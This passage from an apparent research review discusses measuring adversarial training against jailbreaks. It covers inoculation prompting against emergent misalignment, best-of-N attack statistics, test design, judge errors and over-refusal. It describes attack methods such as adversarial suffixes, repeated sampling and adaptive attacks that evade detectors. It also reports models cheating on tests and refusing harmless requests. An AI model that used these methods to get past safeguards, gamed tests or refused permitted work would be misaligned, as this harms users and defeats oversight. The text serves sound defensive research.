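The same approach worked on more serious traits. Tan and colleagues added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three training datasets that normally cause emergent misalignment, including one of insecure code. The models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, but misbehaved much less in other situations. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75–90% reduction in emergent misalignment when Anthropic researchers used inoculation prompting in production training.

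Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on programs that cheat by passing only the test shown in the question. After fine-tuning with instructions that asked for this cheating, the model cheated less and wrote more correct programs than it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the unwanted trait less surprising. Suppose a model would give a Spanish answer with probability 0.01. The training loss, −log p, is about 4.6, so training changes the model a lot to make Spanish more likely. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1, and the model has little left to learn. Wichers and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In four of five cases, instructions that were better at producing the bad behaviour before training also tended to be better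 at preventing it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model did not follow the instructions, so they could not test the relationship.

However, the trait does not disappear. Tan and colleagues could bring it back fairly easily with other prompts, including a coding prompt with no request for broader misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the training instruction could trigger misalignment even if they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but still present when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning.

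Riché and colleagues tried to avoid these triggers by replacing the instruction with a removable add-on to the model. They trained the add-on to produce the bad trait, attached it during fine-tuning and then discarded it. In three experiments, they found no new triggers with the basic version, but across all their tests it preserved less of the behaviour they wanted the model to learn.

In inoculation prompting, developers pair a request for bad behaviour with the bad behaviour itself, whereas adversarial training pairs it with a refusal. The model learns to misbehave when asked, and the aim is to keep it from doing so otherwise. This protects the model from flaws in its training data, but not from a user who wants it to misbehave.

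Inoculation prompting may even help such a user. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, it made the model more likely to follow instructions to produce the unwanted behaviour. One of the two also became more likely to answer harmful requests in general. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding training examples in which the model refuses harmful instructions.

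## How can a test show that protection reaches full-strength attacks?

Researchers measure the protection from adversarial training in different ways, including percentage-point drops, relative reductions and average harm scores. They also allow attackers different amounts of effort and use different judges. Vaccine trials have a standard measure of protection that makes such results easier to compare, and epidemiologists have studied how it can mislead.

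### Vaccine efficacy

Vaccine efficacy (VE) compares the risk of infection or disease in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Halloran, Struchiner and Longini (1997), in *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines*, give the general formula as

VE = 1 − (risk in the vaccinated group / risk in the unvaccinated group)

For adversarial training, the risk is the attack success rate, and the unvaccinated group is the same model without the training. Training on short suffixes cut PAIR's success rate against Vicuna from 84% to 42% in the best case. That is an efficacy of 1 − 42/84, or 50%, against PAIR at the effort allowed in that test. With 100 requests per model, the 95% confidence interval for efficacy would run from about 36% to 61%.

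A fall in attack success from 4% to 2% also counts as 50% efficacy, so researchers should report the two success rates along with the ratio. Efficacy means little if the attack rarely works on the untrained model, as in the test where CLAMP seemed to give 79.6% protection.

Efficacy also depends on how heavily people are exposed. Halloran and colleagues describe a 1930s trial of a whooping cough vaccine. The vaccine's efficacy was 85% among all the children but 61% among those exposed at home, where 29 of 83 vaccinated children and 143 of 160 unvaccinated children fell ill. Heavier exposure at home may be part of the reason for the lower figure.

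### Leaky and all-or-nothing protection

A vaccine with 50% efficacy could work in two very different ways. A leaky vaccine halves everyone's risk at each exposure, while an all-or-nothing vaccine protects half of the recipients completely and the rest not at all. (This is a narrower meaning of "leaky" than in the Marek's disease example, where it meant that vaccinated birds could still catch and spread the virus.)

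The leaky and all-or-nothing vaccines look the same after one exposure but differ after repeated exposures, as *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* (Edlefsen, 2014) explains. If every exposure would infect an unvaccinated person, the leaky vaccine protects half of the people exposed once but only 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, of those exposed nine times, while the all-or-nothing vaccine protects half of both groups.

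Protection against Covid-19 seems to be at least partly leaky. *Evidence of leaky protection following COVID-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Lind, Dorion and colleagues, 2023) covers people in Connecticut prisons. During the Omicron wave, vaccination cut the rate of infection by about 43% among people with no known exposure, by 31% among those with an infected person in their cellblock, and by 4%, which could be due to chance, among those with an infected cellmate. An all-or-nothing vaccine should have worked about equally well in all three groups, although the researchers caution that they may not have accounted for every difference between the groups.

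Lee, Nande and colleagues (2025) note in *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* that researchers usually can't tell which kind of protection a vaccine gives, because that takes repeated, known exposures. But developers can send a model the same harmful request a thousand times, restoring its original state before each attempt.

### One hundred requests, twenty attempts

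Suppose a developer tests a model with 100 harmful requests, and 10% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. If every request has an independent 10% chance of success each time, the expected number that succeed at least once in 20 attempts is

100 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 88

If 10 of the requests always succeed and the other 90 never do, only 10 will have succeeded after 20 attempts at each. A test with one attempt per request can't distinguish these two models, although one is far more dangerous than the other.

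Even two attempts per request would help tell the models apart. The first model would fail at least once on about 19 requests and both times on about one, while the second would fail both times on the same 10. *The Great Pretender* (2026) recommends counting an attack as successful only if every attempt succeeds, to separate reliable attacks from occasional ones.

The training's efficacy can also change with the number of attempts. Suppose each independent attempt at a request had a 20% chance of success before training and has a 10% chance afterwards. Efficacy is 50% for one attempt, but 20 attempts would succeed on about 99 of every 100 requests before training and 88 after it, an efficacy of 11%. If training had instead made half of the requests completely safe and left the others unchanged, efficacy would be 50% for any number of attempts.

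### Which pattern do models show?

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), Feng, Liu and colleagues tried each of 159 harmful requests from HarmBench 10,000 times. They used three attacks on two models, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The attacks were text augmentation, which randomly scrambles words and changes letters; ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes; and Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests.

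They used a beta distribution to describe how success rates vary between requests. Depending on its two parameters, α and β, the distribution can be a narrow hump, with every request about equally easy, or a U shape, with most requests either very easy or nearly impossible. The average success rate is α/(α + β). *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* uses the same distribution for vaccines that fall between leaky and all-or-nothing.

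The averages in this table come from the fitted distributions, while the last column gives measured results.

| Attack | Model | Average success per attempt | Requests broken within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text augmentation | Llama 3.1 | 5% | 98% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 | 10% | 99% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 | 68% | 100% |
| Text augmentation | GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 93% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | Nearly 100% |
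| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 75% |

Most of these results are closer to the leaky pattern, since nearly every request eventually succeeded. The exception is ADV-LLM against GPT-4.1-mini, which had the highest average of the three attacks on that model but still failed on a quarter of the requests after 1,000 attempts. Text augmentation was less effective on the first attempt but overtook ADV-LLM by the fifteenth.

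Even the leakier cases leak less than the worked example. Jailbreak-R1's average success rate against Llama 3.1 was about 10%, the same as in the example, but its fitted distribution implies that 20 attempts would break about 63% of requests, compared with 88% in the example. This estimate is rough because it comes from one of the three cases out of 12 in which the distribution did not pass the statistical tests of fit.

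The success rate per attempt also varies more between requests on some models than on others. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) attacked five open models by adding random noise to the embeddings of harmful prompts. The fitted figures imply that about two-thirds of requests had a success rate between 3% and 8% per attempt on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which is fairly close to the leaky pattern. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the range was 0.2% to 7%. The larger model would therefore have many more requests on which it seems safe after a few dozen attempts but fails within a thousand.

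The models in these two studies had at most ordinary safety training. The closest evidence for a model trained on attacks is the test of Claude Opus 4.5, in which strong prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with 100. If every attempt in every case had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time, so Opus 4.5 also seems to fall between the two patterns.

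None of these experiments shows whether adversarial training itself gives leaky protection. To find out, researchers would have to measure each request's success rate before and after training, and check whether most rates fell by a similar proportion or some fell to zero while others stayed the same.

### A test design

A convincing test needs several parts, because each one permits a different conclusion.

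| Part of the test | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| A control model without adversarial training | The training caused the difference in attack success |
| Rising levels of search effort and attack size | Protection holds up to the highest levels tested |
| Whole families of attack kept out of training | Protection transfers to those families |
| Attackers who adapt to the defence | If they succeed, the protection fails within the threat model; if they fail, it holds against attackers like them |
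| The same tests after further training | Protection survives that kind of training |

The control group in a vaccine trial usually gets a placebo injection. A control model should likewise get as much extra training as the attack-trained model, but on plain harmful requests and refusals, with no attacks. Otherwise, a developer can't tell whether practice on attacks helped or whether any extra refusal training would have done as well. The attacker should also search for new attacks on each model separately, because attacks developed against the control and reused on the attack-trained model would make the training look more effective than it is.

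As another control, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, recommend sending each request without a jailbreak as many times as the attacker tries. When they sent 50 harmful requests to a Llama 2 model once each, none succeeded. When they sent each one 100 times, about half succeeded at least once, according to the strictest of their three automatic judges. Without this comparison, they might have credited a jailbreak with successes that came from asking repeatedly.

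To measure the effect of search effort, developers can plot efficacy for 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, or for increasingly long searches. They should vary attack size separately before combining the two, since a 120-token suffix is a weak test if the search is too short to make use of it. When the largest test is too expensive, Feng and colleagues estimate its result from a smaller one:

s_N = 1 − (1 − s_n) · (n/N)^α

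Here s_n is the share of requests broken within n attempts, s_N is the share expected to be broken within N, and α comes from the fitted beta distribution. If 60% of requests are broken within 100 attempts and α is 0.5, about 87% should be broken within 1,000. In their tests, estimates from 100 attempts missed the true result at 1,000 by an average of 1.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes that a request not broken in 100 attempts never will be, missed by 12 points.

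The formula assumes independent attempts, so it does not cover attacks such as PAIR and GCG, which use earlier failures to improve later attempts. Biroli also argues that the exponent changes as the number of attempts grows, which makes estimates far beyond the measured range risky. Developers have to run a long adaptive search to find out how well a model resists one.

The test needs attack families that played no part in training or in any decision about it, including which version of the model to keep. Changing only the requests isn't enough, and neither is holding out a single family, since CHASE training helped much more against TAP than against the closely related PAIR.

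A test should give adaptive attackers everything the threat model allows. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* describes a demanding test of a jailbreak detector. The attacker has access to the detector and to the model's parameters and gradients, and modifies the GCG attack to evade the detector while jailbreaking the model.

No set of attacks can show that a large model resists the strongest attack the threat model allows, because somebody may later find a better one. When the best known attacks already succeed on almost every request against the control, a better attack can only lower the measured efficacy. Wong and colleagues avoided this problem for small networks and small perturbations by proving that no allowed attack could make the network misclassify certain images. For a language model, developers can at most show that protection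 reaches the strongest attackers they could recruit or build.

In the last part of the test, developers should fine-tune the control and the trained model on the same new examples and then attack both again. If both become easier to jailbreak but efficacy stays the same, the fine-tuning has weakened refusals in general. If efficacy falls towards zero, the fine-tuning has removed the protection that adversarial training added.

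### Who decides whether an attack worked?

Nguyen and colleagues' result with repeated requests depends heavily on the judge. The strictest judge, a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was, scored 50% of the requests as having succeeded at least once. The figure was 80% with a trained classifier and 100% with keyword matching, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. One researcher's informal reading of the answers gave about 42%.

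The gap was even larger for requests translated into languages with little training data. These succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by keyword matching and 2.7% when scored by the language model. When the researchers checked 50 of Vicuna's answers, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

A change of judge can also change which model looks safest. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models with 250 prompts each. Their rule-based judge counted an answer as a successful attack unless it contained a listed refusal phrase or had fewer than 50 characters. The other judge, a language model, labelled each answer as harmful, partly harmful, a refusal or confused.

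| Model | Rule-based judge | Language-model judge, harmful or partly harmful | Language-model judge, harmful only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 40.8% | 18.4% | 0.4% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 39.6% | 62.0% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 39.6% | 30.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 22.4% | 29.2% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 18.4% | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 16.8% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
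| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 11.2% | 20.0% | 2.8% |

The first judge, which was rule-based, rated Llama 3.1 the most vulnerable model and more than twice as easy to jailbreak as Llama 3. The second judge found almost no difference between them. Much of the gap arose because the first judge's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes. It counted at least 49 of Llama 3.1's refusals as successful attacks because they contained curly ones. Correcting only those errors would lower Llama 3.1's attack success rate to about 21%.

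The language-model judge may also be wrong. It saw only the first 500 characters of each answer, and Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked it against human labels. In a preliminary check, a non-expert found much less harm than the judge did.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with people more thoroughly, using 596 answers with human labels. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, though about one in six of the answers it flagged were harmless. Three general-purpose language models caught between 6% and 65%. Adding a refusal sentence to the start of a harmful answer changed these models' verdicts 39–88% of the time. This is a particular concern for adversarial training because a trained model might learn to begin with a refusal and then answer anyway.

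False alarms by the judge lower measured efficacy, while missed successes leave it unchanged if the judge misses the same share on both models. Suppose training cuts the true success rate from 40% to 4%, an efficacy of 90%. If the judge misses half of the successes on both models, the measured rates are 20% and 2%, and efficacy is still 90%. But if it wrongly counts 10% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rates are 46% and 13.6%, and efficacy appears to be only about 70%. Repeated attempts make this problem worse. With 100 attempts per request, a judge that wrongly flags 5% of refusals will almost certainly flag at least one, so a model that always refuses would appear to fail on nearly every request.

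Missed successes cancel out only if the judge misses the same share of successful attacks on both models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that the accuracy of language-model judges depends on the combination of attack and model, so researchers can't assume the shares are equal. They should have people label a sample of answers from the control and the trained model separately, for each kind of attack.

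### Side effects

A model that refused every request would have 100% efficacy against jailbreaks but be useless. Tests therefore need harmless requests too, including ones that look harmful. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the refusal of such harmless requests to the model's internal activations, which do not clearly separate them from malicious ones.

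Ordinary benchmarks can fail to show that a defence makes models refuse harmless requests. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), models using Self-Reminder or RPO refused fewer than 1% of standard science, mathematics and coding questions, but the two defences raised the refusal rate on XSTest's safe questions by 8 and 16 percentage points. Self-Reminder, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt, was the most effective of the four defences that Niloy and Rahaman tried, but they did not measure how many harmless requests it caused their models to refuse.

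Those defences do not retrain the model, but adversarial training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Command-V* (2025) describes models fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts that included both harmful jailbreaks and harmless requests written in a similar style. Human annotators found that these models still tended to refuse more of the harmless requests in the test. Llama models trained with CHASE, DAT or CAT answered fewer than half of XSTest's safe questions.

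Adversarial training can also make a model's answers worse, as CAT did in Fu and Wang's experiment with Mistral. This damage can inflate efficacy because attackers get worse answers too. Developers can check for it by comparing the trained model with the control on difficult, harmless tasks.

These side effects are not inevitable. Over-refusal stayed low after ASCoT, and Ackerman and Panickssery's model refused fewer harmless requests than it had before training against many-shot jailbreaks. To compare two methods fairly, researchers can adjust each until both models refuse the same share of harmless requests and are about equally useful. They can then measure how many attacks succeed against each model.
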